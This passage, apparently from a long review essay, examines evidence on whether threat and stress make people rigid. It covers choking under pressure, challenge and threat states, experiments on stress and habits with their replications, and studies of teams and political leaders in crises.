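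Beilock and DeCaro (2007), in *From Poor Performance to Success Under Stress*, found that pressure could help. Without pressure, people with large working memories were more likely to keep using the long calculation, but under pressure they turned to the short one. Beilock and DeCaro argue that pressure uses up working memory and so pushes people toward methods that need less of it. On that view, whether pressure appears to make people rigid depends on which method is easier. A long method may be the easier one for someone who has practised it until it takes no thought, but it may still be hard work after only a few practice problems.

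Other tests of flexibility give equally mixed results. Grant Shields and colleagues combined studies of acute stress and found that it impaired working memory and the ability to switch between rules. But they also found that stress improved people's ability to hold back a strong response, which is nearly the opposite of what drive theory predicts. Shields (2017) repeats this finding in *Response*, which defends the analysis. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argues that Shields and colleagues put several tasks in the wrong category, so the improvement is less certain than the impairments.

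Individual experiments on switching also disagree. *Perceived chronic stress influences the effect of acute stress on cognitive flexibility* cites work in which stressed people, especially men, were more likely to keep using a rule that no longer worked. In *Cognitive Control Under Stress*, calm people switched tasks more efficiently when they had longer to prepare, but people taking a stressful intelligence test did not benefit from the extra time. However, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports an experiment in which people had to look either toward a target or away from it. Before a stressful procedure, they were slower to look toward a target if they had just had to look away from one, but afterwards this delay disappeared. Looking toward something that has just appeared is an extremely well-practised response, so stress may have helped here because the task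 required an old habit.

### Choking under pressure

Highly skilled people who perform badly when it matters are the clearest exception to the idea that pressure strengthens practised responses. For example, a golfer who has made the same short putt thousands of times may miss it on the last hole of a tournament. If pressure simply strengthened the dominant response, this golfer would be very unlikely to miss.

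Roy Baumeister's *Choking Under Pressure* (1984) gave the standard explanation of why people perform worse under pressure. He defined pressure as anything that makes it more important to do well on a particular occasion. He argued that people who badly want to do well start to monitor how they carry out the task, and that this disrupts skills they have practised until they no longer need to think about the steps. In three experiments, people performed worse when they attended to their own movements. In three more, they performed worse under pressure from competition, an offer of money or an audience. Performance declined less in people who were habitually self-conscious, perhaps because they were used to performing while thinking about themselves.

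Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested the explanation further in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001). They first asked golfers what they remembered about a putt they had just made. Experts remembered less than novices, as one would expect if experts putt without attending to each step. When given an oddly shaped putter, which disrupted their routine, the experts remembered more.

They then trained some beginners to putt with simple practice, some while listening for a particular word, and some in front of a video camera. In the final test, the experimenters offered them money if they and a partner both improved, and said that the partner had already done so. Under this pressure, the people who had simply practised and those who had learned with a distraction got worse, but those who had learned in front of the camera did not. If distraction caused choking, learning with a distraction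 should have protected people from it. The camera had presumably accustomed people to thinking about their own performance, whereas listening for words had given them practice only at dividing their attention.

In another of their experiments, pressure improved beginners' performance early in training but worsened it after much more practice, the reverse of what drive theory predicts. This seems to be the most damaging single result for the simple version of the theory, because it compares the same people on the same task at different stages of learning.

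A golfer who chokes starts attending again to the steps of a movement that had become automatic, which is the opposite of relying more heavily on habit. Choking could count as a return to something old, because beginners also control a movement step by step, but it is not a return to what the golfer has practised most. The remedy also differs, since the usual advice to someone acting out of habit is to stop and think, which a choking golfer should avoid.

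The monitoring explanation doesn't cover everything. In Beilock and Carr's study, pressure harmed putting but not a form of arithmetic with letters that still required working memory. They later found that pressure did harm difficult arithmetic, mostly among people with large working memories, apparently because these people normally relied on methods that use a lot of working memory. This doesn't fit easily with the view that a large working memory protects people from falling back on simpler responses. Pressure therefore seems to harm mental work by taking away attention, and practised movements by directing too much attention to their steps.

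Some problems are hard because careful step-by-step work does not solve them. DeCaro, Wieth and Beilock (2007) describe one in which a person must tie together two strings hanging at opposite ends of a room. The solution is to tie a screwdriver to one string and swing it like a pendulum, which requires ignoring what a screwdriver is normally for. In BrainFacts' *How Pressure Can Shape Problem Solving in High-Stakes Roles*, the neuroscientist John Kounios says that anxious or frightened people rely more on analytical thinking and that a low sense of threat helps with insight. If he is right, a threatened person could miss the new solution while thinking hard, and an observer might wrongly attribute the failure to habit.

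### Challenge and threat

Psychologists who study reactions to pressure distinguish a challenge state from a threat state. People are in a challenge state when they judge that their resources, such as skill, knowledge and support from others, match or exceed the demands of the situation, and in a threat state when they judge that the demands exceed their resources. Two golfers facing the same putt can react differently because only one expects to make it. This meaning of "threat" is narrower than the one in threat-rigidity theory. A manager who fears for the firm's survival but is confident of saving it faces a threat in Staw and colleagues' sense, but is in a challenge state.

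Challenge and threat states both raise arousal, so any difference between them is a problem for a theory that relies on arousal alone. In a challenge state, the heart pumps more blood and the vessels relax, which delivers oxygen efficiently to the brain and muscles. In a threat state, the vessels tighten and the heart's output changes little or falls. Researchers can therefore measure the states from people's circulation as well as by asking them.

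Moore, Vine and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of challenge and threat states on performance*, used different instructions to put 127 people into a challenge or threat state before they made six golf putts. The challenge group putted more accurately. Differences in how people moved the putter explained part of the gap, which fits the idea that threat disturbs the movement itself. In a study of sprint cycling, people in a challenge state paid less attention to their own movements. People in a threat state may be the ones who choke, although neither experiment tested this directly.

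*Decisions Under Distress* describes an experiment that comes closer to rigidity. Researchers gave people positive or negative feedback to produce a challenge or threat state, then asked them questions that people usually answer by starting from a number they know and adjusting it. For example, someone estimating when George Washington became president might start from 1776 and move forward. People in the challenge condition moved further from their starting point than people in the threat condition. Staying close to the starting point is a small-scale version of relying on prior knowledge, and in this experiment it depended on the kind of stress people were under.

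The broader evidence links challenge states to slightly better performance than threat states. *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) combined 62 studies of 7,418 people on tasks including mathematics, darts and computer games. In the studies with a low risk of bias, people's own judgments of their resources and the task's demands correlated with performance at 0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation. A cardiovascular index correlated with performance at 0.08 when measured before the task and 0.16 when measured during it. Cardiac output, one of the main physiological signs of challenge, was not reliably related to performance.

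Individual studies vary far more than these averages suggest. In one, all ten elite junior cricketers given challenge instructions completed a batting task, but only one of the ten given threat instructions did. A later study did not reproduce a well-known finding that challenge states predict performance over a whole season, and a relatively large, preregistered experiment on computer gamers found no relationship between challenge or threat states and performance. Hase and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and two of their five checks suggested publication bias. Many of the studies also measured confidence without changing it, and people who expect to do well are often right because they are more skilled.

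Nearly all of these experiments measure how well people performed, so a poor result doesn't show whether someone clung to an old method, abandoned a good one or shook too much to hold the dart. For threat-rigidity theory, the most useful part of this work is its distinction between people who expect to cope and people who don't. Staw and colleagues drew a similar distinction for groups, arguing that a group's response depends on whether its members think they can win, but they left it out of their account of individuals. An experiment that makes people tense without recording whether they expect to cope may average two different reactions.

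### From the laboratory to emergencies

People in these experiments risked at most a few dollars, an unpleasant shock or a blow to their pride, usually for less than an hour, and they could leave. The experiments are still informative about causes because Keinan assigned the threats and Cowen assigned the personality reports. Both researchers therefore knew what people would have done without these treatments, which a researcher studying a real disaster does not. If a mild threat makes some people stop searching early, fear of this kind can clearly have that effect.

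If the inverted U holds, a mild stressor may fall on one side of the peak and an emergency on the other, so greater danger may have a different effect, not just a stronger one. Laboratory stressors also vary. *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses* (Dickerson and Kemeny, 2004) reviewed 208 studies and found that their effects on cortisol, a stress hormone, differed widely. Performance tasks raised cortisol if people could not control the outcome or if others might judge them badly. Two experiments on stress may therefore have put their participants under quite different amounts of it.

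The few results from people who face danger in their work do not show that performance generally collapses under stress. *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets* reports that military cadets did better on a test of attention and sequencing after a parachute jump than before it, though people often improve on such tests the second time. In *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, Akinola describes an experiment in which police officers went through a stressful procedure and then decided whether to shoot in a computer simulation. Those whose cortisol rose most made fewer errors, particularly with armed Black targets. The officers had trained for such decisions and the cadets for the jump, so these results may reflect familiarity with the threat as much as the effects of stress.

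Practice is the other large difference. A participant in the water-jar task has used the long method about half a dozen times, whereas a pilot or firefighter may have rehearsed a procedure for years. A stronger habit should be harder to abandon, but experts also know more about when a procedure does not apply, and the water-jar task can't show which matters more. A better test would take people with years of practice at an emergency procedure, change the situation so that the procedure is wrong, and frighten half of them. Simulators already make the first two steps possible, but frightening people in a simulator is difficult because they know they are not in danger.

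## Experiments on stress, goals and habits

Someone who keeps using the long method with the water jars may be acting out of habit, or may still think it is the quickest way to finish. Researchers can separate these possibilities with outcome devaluation, a test also used on animals, in which they check whether an action stops once its result has lost its value. The test does not rely on people's stated reasons, and researchers could adapt it for AI models.

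### Chocolate milk and orange juice

Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, tested this on students in Bochum, Germany. About half of the students held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and a camera filmed them. The rest held a hand in warm water, unobserved. About 20 minutes later, when cortisol should have been near its peak, all the students began a learning task, holding plastic tubes between their lips.

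On each trial, participants clicked on one of two symbols. The better symbol delivered a sip of chocolate milk half the time in one kind of trial, and orange juice half the time in another. The worse symbol in each pair gave nothing except an occasional sip of peppermint tea. After half an hour, most had learned to favor the better symbols. Everyone then ate either oranges or chocolate pudding until they wanted no more. Someone full of oranges should want orange juice less but still want chocolate milk. Finally, participants saw the same symbols again, but no milk or juice came.

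The unstressed students stopped favoring the symbol for the food they had just eaten. In the first 15 test trials for that food, they leaned toward the worse symbol, while still choosing the better symbol for the other food. The stressed students chose both of the better symbols about equally often, although by their own ratings their liking for the eaten food had dropped as much as the unstressed students' had.

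This looks like habit, but stress may have kept some students from learning which symbol led to which drink. After the experiment, 58% of the unstressed students could match the symbols to the drinks, compared with only 28% of the stressed ones. Without that knowledge, a student could hardly plan to avoid orange juice. Schwabe and Wolf also excluded seven students who never learned the task, five of them from the stress group, and 13 who turned out to dislike one of the foods, leaving 60 of the original 80.

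Threat-rigidity theory is about people who learned a response before the threat arrived. Schwabe and Wolf (2010), in *Socially evaluated cold pressor stress after instrumental learning favors habits*, tested something closer to that situation by moving the ice water to after the learning and the meal. They analysed 51 people. The stressed group again kept choosing the symbol for the food they no longer wanted, though this time they knew what the symbols did as well as the unstressed group. The effect appeared mainly in the first 15 trials, whereas in the first experiment it was still present in the third set of 15. After those first 15 trials, everyone chose at random, presumably because they had noticed that no milk or juice was coming.

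In the stress group, people whose cortisol rose more also chose the unwanted food more often, with a correlation of 0.57. The group had only 28 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.78. Schwabe and Wolf suggested that stress had weakened people's ability to hold back a learned response. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by Shields and colleagues that stress improves this ability, although Dang disputes that finding.

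Navigation experiments seem to show a similar change. Ness and Calabrese describe tasks in which people or rats can find a target either by using the layout of the whole space or by heading for one nearby landmark. Stress before training made both species more likely to use the landmark, and their overall performance did not necessarily suffer. Schwabe and Wolf (2013), in *Stress and multiple memory systems*, therefore argued that the shift is generally adaptive. But someone who heads for a landmark may still want to reach the target, so these experiments cannot replace devaluation tests.

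### Prolonged stress in rats

Holding a hand in ice water causes only brief stress, so it is a poor model of a crisis that lasts for months. In *Chronic Stress Causes Frontostriatal Reorganization and Affects Decision-Making*, Dias-Ferreira, Sousa and colleagues (2009) studied rats after prolonged stress. When the rats worked for rewards, changing a reward's value no longer changed the stressed rats' choices.

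Parts of the rats' prefrontal cortex and inner striatum, a region deep in the brain, had also shrunk, while the outer striatum had grown. These changes matter because, in earlier experiments, rats with damage to the first two areas kept performing an action regardless of the value of its outcome, and rats with damage to the outer striatum failed to form habits even after long training. *Chronic stress dials the brain from adaptive to habitual behaviors* (Bownds, 2009) reports that the rats returned to normal behavior after four weeks without stress.

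The researchers imposed the stress themselves, so its effect on the rats is fairly clear. But the study is little evidence about stress that lasts only an hour, which is too short for brain regions to shrink or grow much. If stress has a similar effect on people, that effect could outlast the crisis that caused it. If the working-memory argument is right, though, people should be able to plan again as soon as they stop worrying.

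### Two exact replications

In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both Bochum experiments as closely as they could. They registered their plans in advance, got the original materials from Schwabe, and recruited enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as the originals.

Much of the procedure worked. The ice water raised cortisol and blood pressure, people learned the symbols about as well as in Bochum, and they ate similar amounts. In neither replication did the stressed and unstressed groups differ in how they treated the two foods. But the unstressed people did not behave as they had in Bochum:

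| | Bochum, 2009 | First replication | Bochum, 2010 | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of stress | Before learning | Before learning | After learning and eating | After learning and eating |
| People analysed | 60 | 80 | 51 | 95 |
| Average hunger before and after eating (0 to 100) | 64, then 35 | 57, then 8 | 57, then 28 | 60, then 12 |
| Unstressed people chose the eaten food less than the other food | Yes | No | Yes | No |
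| Stressed people chose the eaten food less than the other food | No | No | No | No |

The fourth row is the problem, because these experiments can detect an effect of stress only if calm people act on their goals. Suppose that calm people choose the food they still want 40 percentage points more often than the food they have just eaten, and that stress halves this gap. The gap would then be 40 points in the calm group and 20 in the stressed group. If calm people show no gap, however, stress has nothing to reduce, and the groups will match however strong its effect is. A clear null result would have shown both calm and stressed people acting on their goals. Smeets and colleagues calculated that their data strongly favored "no difference" between the groups on the critical comparison, by 37 to 1 in the first study and 156 to 1 in the second. Those figures show that the groups behaved alike,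 but they would have done so even if stress does weaken goal-directed choice.

The replications are still some evidence against the original claim. In both studies, stressed people chose the two better symbols less often in the test than at the end of learning, and their choices fell about as much as those of unstressed people. If they had been acting out of habit, they should have kept choosing those symbols. They may have noticed quickly that no drinks were coming, but in Bochum the stressed groups persisted for at least the first 15 trials under the same conditions.

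It isn't clear why the unstressed people stopped distinguishing between the foods. One possibility is that they were too full to want anything. Their hunger fell much further than it had in Bochum, and in the first replication they ended up liking both drinks about equally. It is sensible for someone who wants neither drink to choose between the symbols at random. But in the second replication, people liked the drink that matched their meal about half a standard deviation less than the other one, and still didn't choose accordingly.

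Smeets and colleagues also considered whether the pandemic, during which they had recruited their participants, could explain their results. They noted that the stress and control groups had similar cortisol and blood pressure at the start, but that comparison would miss a rise in stress that affected both groups. A better reason to doubt this explanation is that participants didn't keep choosing both of the better symbols, as they should have if the pandemic had pushed them into habit.

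A more general weakness of the method is that researchers infer a habit from the absence of an effect. People who are bored or have forgotten which symbol does what will also fail to change their behavior when an outcome loses its value. The samples are also unusual, because only 20% to 25% of the people whom Smeets and colleagues screened met the original entry requirements, which included liking all the foods.

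Other versions of the test have given conflicting results. *Does acute stress influence the Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer effect?* (Steins-Loeber, Lörsch and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Pritchard and colleagues in which people could work for water or crisps. Drinking water until they were full changed stressed people's choices less than calm people's, as expected from the Bochum results. In 2022, however, Buabang and colleagues devalued a food by giving it an unpleasant taste, and people under stress still avoided it. Wolf, who had worked on both Bochum experiments, was one of Buabang's co-authors.

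Steins-Loeber and colleagues tested 59 smokers who liked chocolate. The smokers could press one key to earn cigarette points and another to earn chocolate points. A symbol they had learned to associate with smoking made them press the cigarette key more often, but ice water, used to induce stress, did not strengthen this effect. The symbols influenced only participants who had noticed what the symbols predicted. This suggests that conscious expectations were involved, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about habit.

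### The Dresden experiments

A test that measures habits directly avoids the problem with the replications, as long as the unstressed group shows habits. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) used such a test on 129 people in Dresden, in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*. In the first stage, people saw pictures of objects and learned which of two keys would turn the background blue and which would turn it orange. For man-made objects such as scissors, the right key produced blue and the left key orange. For natural objects such as a mushroom, the colours were reversed. People practised this for 240 trials.

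Each experiment then put half of its participants under stress. In one, they gave a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic in front of a jury. In the other, they did arithmetic on camera with a foot in ice water. Participants used a foot because they would need their hands for the keys. The remaining participants did harmless versions of the same procedures.

Ten minutes later, everyone began 784 trials of habit training, 98 for each of eight pictures. Each picture now had one key that was always correct. Pressing it won 10 points (worth one cent) for four of the pictures and prevented a loss of 10 points for the other four. Zwosta and colleagues included losses because most earlier experiments had used only rewards, and stress may affect learning from punishment differently than learning from reward.

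In the last stage, people no longer received points, and the colors mattered again. Suppose someone had been trained to press the left key for scissors. If the target color was now orange, the left key was still correct. If it was blue, they had to resist the trained response and press the right key. The extra errors and delays on the second kind of trial measure the strength of the habit. On some other trials, people could press either key.

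The training produced habits, as people made more errors and responded more slowly when the trained key was the wrong one. But stress did not increase either effect, whether people had been winning points or avoiding losses, and it did not make them favor the trained key when they had a free choice. On each of these measures, the data were about five times as likely if stress had no effect as if it had one. The researchers calculated that a sample this size had a more than 99% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and at least an 89% chance of detecting a small one. The stressed group was slower overall, but it had also been slower before the stress.

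This is the best evidence against a general shift to habit, because the test demonstrably worked and two different stressors produced the same result. One limit is that the stress came before the habit training, so people learned the rule about colors while calm and formed the habit while stressed. Threat-rigidity theory describes the reverse order, in which people already have a habit when a threat calls for something new. The habits were also fairly weak. Given a free choice, people pressed the right-hand key 70% of the time if they had trained on it and 64% of the time if they had trained on the left. Even if stress had increased that six-point difference by half, it would have added only three percentage points.

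Zwosta and colleagues collected these data in 2016 and 2018, long before publishing them. Null results are often harder to publish, so other results like this one may remain unpublished.

### Cortisol, working memory and long-term stress

Some researchers think stress has a real effect in certain people that the average hides. Smeets and others reported in 2019 that stress increased habitual responses only in people whose cortisol rose strongly. This fits the correlation in the second Bochum experiment. But 51 of the 63 stressed people in Dresden had a clear cortisol response, and leaving out the other 12 did not change the result. The correlations between cortisol and the three measures of habit were all between −0.06 and 0.05.

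Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because researchers can decide who gets the ice water but not how much a person's cortisol rises. Radenbach and colleagues tested the same people on a stressful day and a calm one. People's cortisol response was related to how they made choices on both days, so strong responders may have been different to begin with. Drugs provide better evidence about hormones because researchers can choose who takes them. In 2011, Schwabe and colleagues reported that a beta-blocker, which blocks some effects of the stress hormones adrenaline and noradrenaline, prevented the shift to habit.

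The evidence for a role of working memory is stronger. In 2013, Ross Otto and colleagues at New York University gave 56 people a working-memory test and then put half of them through the ice-water procedure. Everyone then did a two-step task that separates planning from repeating whatever worked last time, according to Science News' *When stressed, the brain goes ‘cheap’*.

In the usual version of this task, a person first chooses between two options, left and right. Left usually leads to screen A and occasionally to screen B, while right usually leads to B. The person then makes a second choice on that screen and may win some money. Suppose someone chooses left, lands on B, and wins. If they simply repeat what worked, they will choose left again, but if they plan, they will switch to right because it is more likely to lead to B.

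*Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that stress impaired strategies that need working memory but left simpler ones unaffected. Zwosta and colleagues report that a larger cortisol response was associated with less planning, but only among people with low working memory capacity. Using outcome devaluation, Quaedflieg and colleagues (2019) also found that stress increased habitual responses only in people with low working memory capacity.

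The working-memory explanation predicts that stress will impair planning less in people with larger working memories, and Otto and colleagues measured working memory before the stress began. Unlike the findings on cortisol, this prediction has held in two quite different tasks. However, van Timmeren and colleagues found no effect of stress on planning in a small sample doing the two-step task, and Park and colleagues found that stress increased the simpler strategy only after trials without a reward. Zwosta and colleagues also found no effect, but they did not measure working memory, so their result does not test the explanation. It might be because most of their participants had large working memories.

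Failing to plan also differs from acting out of habit. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* links the two by giving people a test of each. But someone who repeats whatever was just rewarded in the two-step task is still responding to rewards, and will switch choices within a few trials if the rewards stop. A manager who behaved this way would be short-sighted but not especially rigid.

There is less evidence that long-term stress makes people more vulnerable. Radenbach and colleagues found that a brief stressor reduced planning only in combination with chronic stress. In the Dresden study, scores on two chronic stress questionnaires were unrelated to the strength of people's habits. This doesn't contradict the rat study, because the Dresden participants were healthy 18- to 30-year-olds who had probably never experienced stress like the rats'.

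Researchers who look for effects in particular groups will find some by chance. If stress has no effect, and a team tests three possible moderators on two independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 26% chance of at least one false positive. So a moderator deserves more confidence if the team named it in advance or another team has replicated it.

### Reading outcomes from brain signals

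Meier and colleagues measured how stressed people represent an outcome before they choose, rather than inferring it only from their choices. Their 58 participants played space traders who offered patterns to aliens in return for picture cards. One kind of card was worth 100 points and the other 20, and each successful trade deducted 5 points. In some rounds, the storage box for one kind of card was full, which made that card worthless. The sensible choice was then to offer the pattern to the wrong alien, who would refuse it, so that the player kept the 5 points.

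Early in the game and halfway through, stressed people avoided worthless trades as well as unstressed people did. By the end, they made more of them, by about 0.7 standard deviations, but only when the worthless card was the one normally worth 100 points. They knew it was worthless, because they took the other card when they could have either for free. This rules out forgetting what the cards were worth, the simplest alternative explanation to habit.

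The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Using a separate memory task, they trained a program to recognize the signals that went with each kind of card and each alien. They then applied it to the period after people saw a pattern and before they chose. Late in the game, the program was worse at detecting the coming card in stressed people than in calm ones, but better at detecting the alien they were about to choose. People whose card signal had faded more tended to make more worthless trades, and so did people whose alien signal had grown. The two changes were not correlated, which is some evidence that stress affects planning and habit separately.

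This is the most detailed evidence for a shift, but the experiment was fairly small. The comparison of card signals used only 41 people, and the groups behaved differently in only one of the three rounds in which the valuable card lost its worth. A stronger alien signal also doesn't prove that people were acting out of habit, since someone following a plan has to think about which alien to choose too. Stressed people may have kept trading partly to avoid being turned down, because a sensible player had to accept a refusal from the alien. Meier and colleagues think this unlikely because the brain signals came from ordinary rounds, in which both groups received about the same number of refusals, but that is a better defense of the brain results than of the trades.

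Most participants either avoided the worthless card or traded for it almost every time, and stressed participants varied widely. The group difference therefore probably means that stress led some people to keep repeating the trade while others planned as before, so an average would poorly predict any one person's behavior.

### What remains of the shift to habit

A short burst of stress does not reliably make people act out of habit. The original experiments were small, their exact replications did not allow the critical test, and the larger Dresden study found no effect. The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim about working memory. Stress probably impairs planning in some people, particularly those with low working memory capacity. Prolonged stress may have a stronger effect, but the clearest evidence for that comes from rats.

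Stressed people who keep choosing a devalued outcome might also be pursuing a different goal. Smeets and colleagues suggest that stress may move short-term goals ahead of long-term ones, as when someone trying to lose weight eats to feel better. This doesn't fit the Bochum results very well, since the stressed students were no hungrier than the others and liked the food no more. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis, also found that stress did not make people more inclined to take a small sum now over a larger one later, though comfort may work differently from money.

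All the human experiments used habits that people had formed within an hour or two. The students in Bochum had 75 trials with each pair of symbols. Meier and colleagues used a longer game, but they doubt that even this was enough to create a habit through repetition alone, because that might take thousands of responses. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people in the laboratory. The stress experiments therefore can't show how stress affects a routine that someone has followed for 20 years.

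For threat-rigidity theory, this means that repeating an old response under threat is weak evidence of habit, because many people who do it probably still expect it to work, as Facit's managers did.

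## Teams and political leaders under threat

The experiments on habit tested people one at a time, but researchers need groups to test the theory's claim about control. The theory predicts that a threatened group that expects to win will use less information and give its dominant members more influence.

Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, illustrates both changes with an ambush in Iraq. A company's commanders believed they were facing a small hit-and-run attack and interpreted conflicting reports to fit that belief. They ordered a reaction force to drive straight into what was actually a large ambush. They also refused valuable help from their battalion, which Kamphuis attributes to a wish to stay in control. He counts this as constriction of control, which partly fits the definition because fewer people took part in the decisions. But authority stayed with the company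 instead of moving up to the battalion. Unless researchers decide beforehand who should gain control, they can interpret almost any outcome as constriction.

### Information and control in small teams

Gladstein and Reilly tested the theory in *Group Decision Making under Threat* (1985), using a management game called Tycoon. They found that groups under threat restricted their use of information, but found no significant constriction of control. Ellis, in *The Effects of Acute Stressors on Transactive Memory and Shared Mental Models* (2003), describes the threatened groups as using fewer communication channels and interacting less than a control group.

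The experiment also included time pressure, which gives people a reason to talk less even when they don't feel threatened. Kamphuis groups Tycoon with simulations that are complex and produce real team behavior but give the experimenter little control.

Argote, Turner and Fichman reported more support for the claim about control in *To Centralize or Not to Centralize* (1989). In their laboratory groups, communication became more centralized under threat, with more of it passing through one member. They also varied uncertainty, which helps distinguish its effect from that of threat. The two usually occur together in a real crisis, and an uncertain group has good reason to consult more people. But centralized communication does not necessarily mean centralized control, because the member who handles most of the messages may only be passing them on.

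Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, pointed out that centralization requires subordinates to defer more to their leader and the leader to take less notice of them. Earlier studies mostly found that subordinates did defer more. Hamblin (1958), for example, found that groups in a crisis were more likely to accept their leader's suggestions. The evidence about leaders was less favorable to the theory. Torrance observed that leaders of military teams felt more need to ask for others' judgments under stress, and Lanzetta found that stressed groups of four asked for more opinions and competed less for leadership.

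Driskell and Salas tested both changes on 78 trainees at a US Navy technical school. Each trainee met a partner over closed-circuit television, either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. The partner was actually a recording. On each of 25 slides, the trainee judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's choice and then made a final decision. The patterns were so evenly matched that neither answer was better, and the partner usually disagreed. Some trainees expected the experimenters to release tear gas during the task and believed that only their own final score would count for the team.

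As the theory predicts, threatened trainees gave way to the lieutenant more often than calm ones did, in 59% of disagreements compared with 43%. But they also gave way more often to the seaman, in about 40% of disagreements compared with 27%. If leaders close themselves off under threat, the threatened trainees should have given way to the seaman less often.

The task made listening unusually easy because the partner's opinion was the only help available and appeared on the screen without the trainee having to ask. The threatened trainees were also responsible for the whole team's score, so they may have wanted to share that responsibility. Driskell and Salas suggest that the head of a large organization might still turn to a few trusted subordinates under threat, while the leader of a small group has nobody else to ask.

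Deference by subordinates can itself be dangerous. In a flight-simulator study by Harper and colleagues, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. The study is strong evidence that first officers defer to captains, but only weak evidence that threat increases deference, since they might have deferred just as much on a routine flight.

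### A threat of thin air

Kamphuis's experiment supports both of the theory's group-level claims. He told civilians in teams of three that they were taking part in a study of performance at high altitude. A physician warned the threatened teams of headaches, palpitations, vomiting and fainting. These teams worked in a climate chamber where they expected the oxygen to fall to the level found at 6,000 meters, although it never changed.

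Each team had to plan the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence and another logistics, while the third led the team. Messages about rebels, snow, broken vehicles and family news kept arriving, and each member received information that the others needed. Software recorded who opened and forwarded what. Kamphuis compared 13 threatened teams with 13 others:

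| Measure | How he obtained it | Under threat | Difference in standard deviations | Significant in a two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening relevant but "hidden" messages | Computer log | Less | 0.72 | No |
| Having an overview of the situation | Questionnaire | Less | 1.03 | Yes |
| Control by the leader | Questionnaire | More | 1.17 | Yes |
| Leader involving others | Questionnaire | Less | 0.76 | No |
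| Deliberation | Content of e-mails | Less | 1.05 | Yes |
| Allocating information within the team | Computer log | Less | 0.90 | Yes |
| Forwarding messages that a teammate had missed | Computer log | Less | 0.71 | No |
| Errors in the plan | Finished plan | More | 2.06 | Yes |

Kamphuis reported all eight differences as significant, but he evidently used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Three of the differences miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test, including the log of opened messages, which is the most direct measure of restricted information. With so few teams, the estimated sizes are also imprecise. The difference in the leader's control, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2 standard deviations. The estimated difference in errors is very large, equivalent to a randomly chosen threatened team making more errors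 than a randomly chosen calm one about 93% of the time.

The evidence on control comes mainly from questionnaires, and frightened people may describe a leader as more controlling even when the leader's behavior hasn't changed. The e-mails don't have this problem, but a team that deliberates less shares both less information and less control, so the e-mails can't be used to test the claims about information and control separately.

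Kamphuis's leaders became more controlling, while the higher-ranking trainees in the tear-gas experiment became more receptive. This difference is harder to explain. One plausible reason is that a leader who has to produce a plan while messages pile up loses time by asking for opinions, whereas the naval trainees received opinions without losing time. In both experiments, good work could not remove the threat. Driskell and Salas note that a flight crew in an emergency can end the danger by performing well, and that groups may respond differently in such cases.

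In a second experiment, Kamphuis gave 174 officer cadets, in 58 teams, a similar planning task. Some teams first clarified their roles and held a guided discussion about who knew what and how to combine that knowledge. Threat harmed coordination and the monitoring of one another's performance only in teams without this fairly modest training. These results do not show whether the training affected how much leaders took over.

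### Losing sight of the team

A group can use less information even if its members notice as much as before, because they stop sharing what they know. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, proposed that the narrowing of attention found in individuals under stress has this effect in teams, as members focus on their own work and lose sight of the group's. They found that stress weakened team perspective and that teams with less of it performed worse. The effect of stress on performance became much smaller once they controlled for team perspective. This is consistent with stress harming performance by weakening team perspective, but team perspective could also merely accompany something else that affects performance, such as how much members talk.

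Ellis found a similar pattern in a computer simulation. Teams under stress tended to know less about who knew what and to agree less about the task, and these problems accounted for part of the effect of stress on performance. Cognitive ability did not protect teams, which is a little surprising given the evidence that working memory protects individuals. Individual ability may not help much if the problem lies in the interactions between members. Criticizing the whole team rather than one member reduced the harm to how teams allocated information.

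Threat does not always make people care less about their group. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* describes an experiment in which 105 people, in groups of three, decided how much to contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group. Fewer people tried to benefit without contributing when they faced electric shocks. But contributing money doesn't require anyone to keep track of what the others know, so a threatened team could become more generous but worse coordinated.

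### Scoring the words of leaders

Political leaders face greater threats than experimenters can create, but researchers can rarely test them directly. In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) studied leaders' diplomatic messages instead. Integrative complexity measures how many viewpoints or aspects of an issue a passage distinguishes and how much it connects them.

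*Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) explains how scorers rate each passage from 1 to 7. A passage scores 1 if its author recognizes only one viewpoint, 3 if the author recognizes at least two, and 5 if the author connects them, for instance through a trade-off. A 7 requires a general principle that explains the connections. If a minister wrote, "They respect only force, so we must send troops," the a passage would score 1. If a colleague replied, "Troops may deter them or frighten them into attacking, so we should send enough to hold the border but too few to cross it," the reply would score about 5, because it combines two opposing effects in one policy.

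A high score for integrative complexity does not mean that a leader is wise. Neville Chamberlain showed comparatively high complexity during the Munich conference, but he was outmaneuvered by Hitler, who did not. Suedfeld and colleagues illustrate the top score of 7 with a passage about "imbalances that always exist" in a socialist economy.

Suedfeld and Tetlock compared the crises of 1914 and 1950, which led to the First World War and the Korean War, with three that leaders settled peacefully: Agadir in 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that ended in war. As each crisis neared its climax, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

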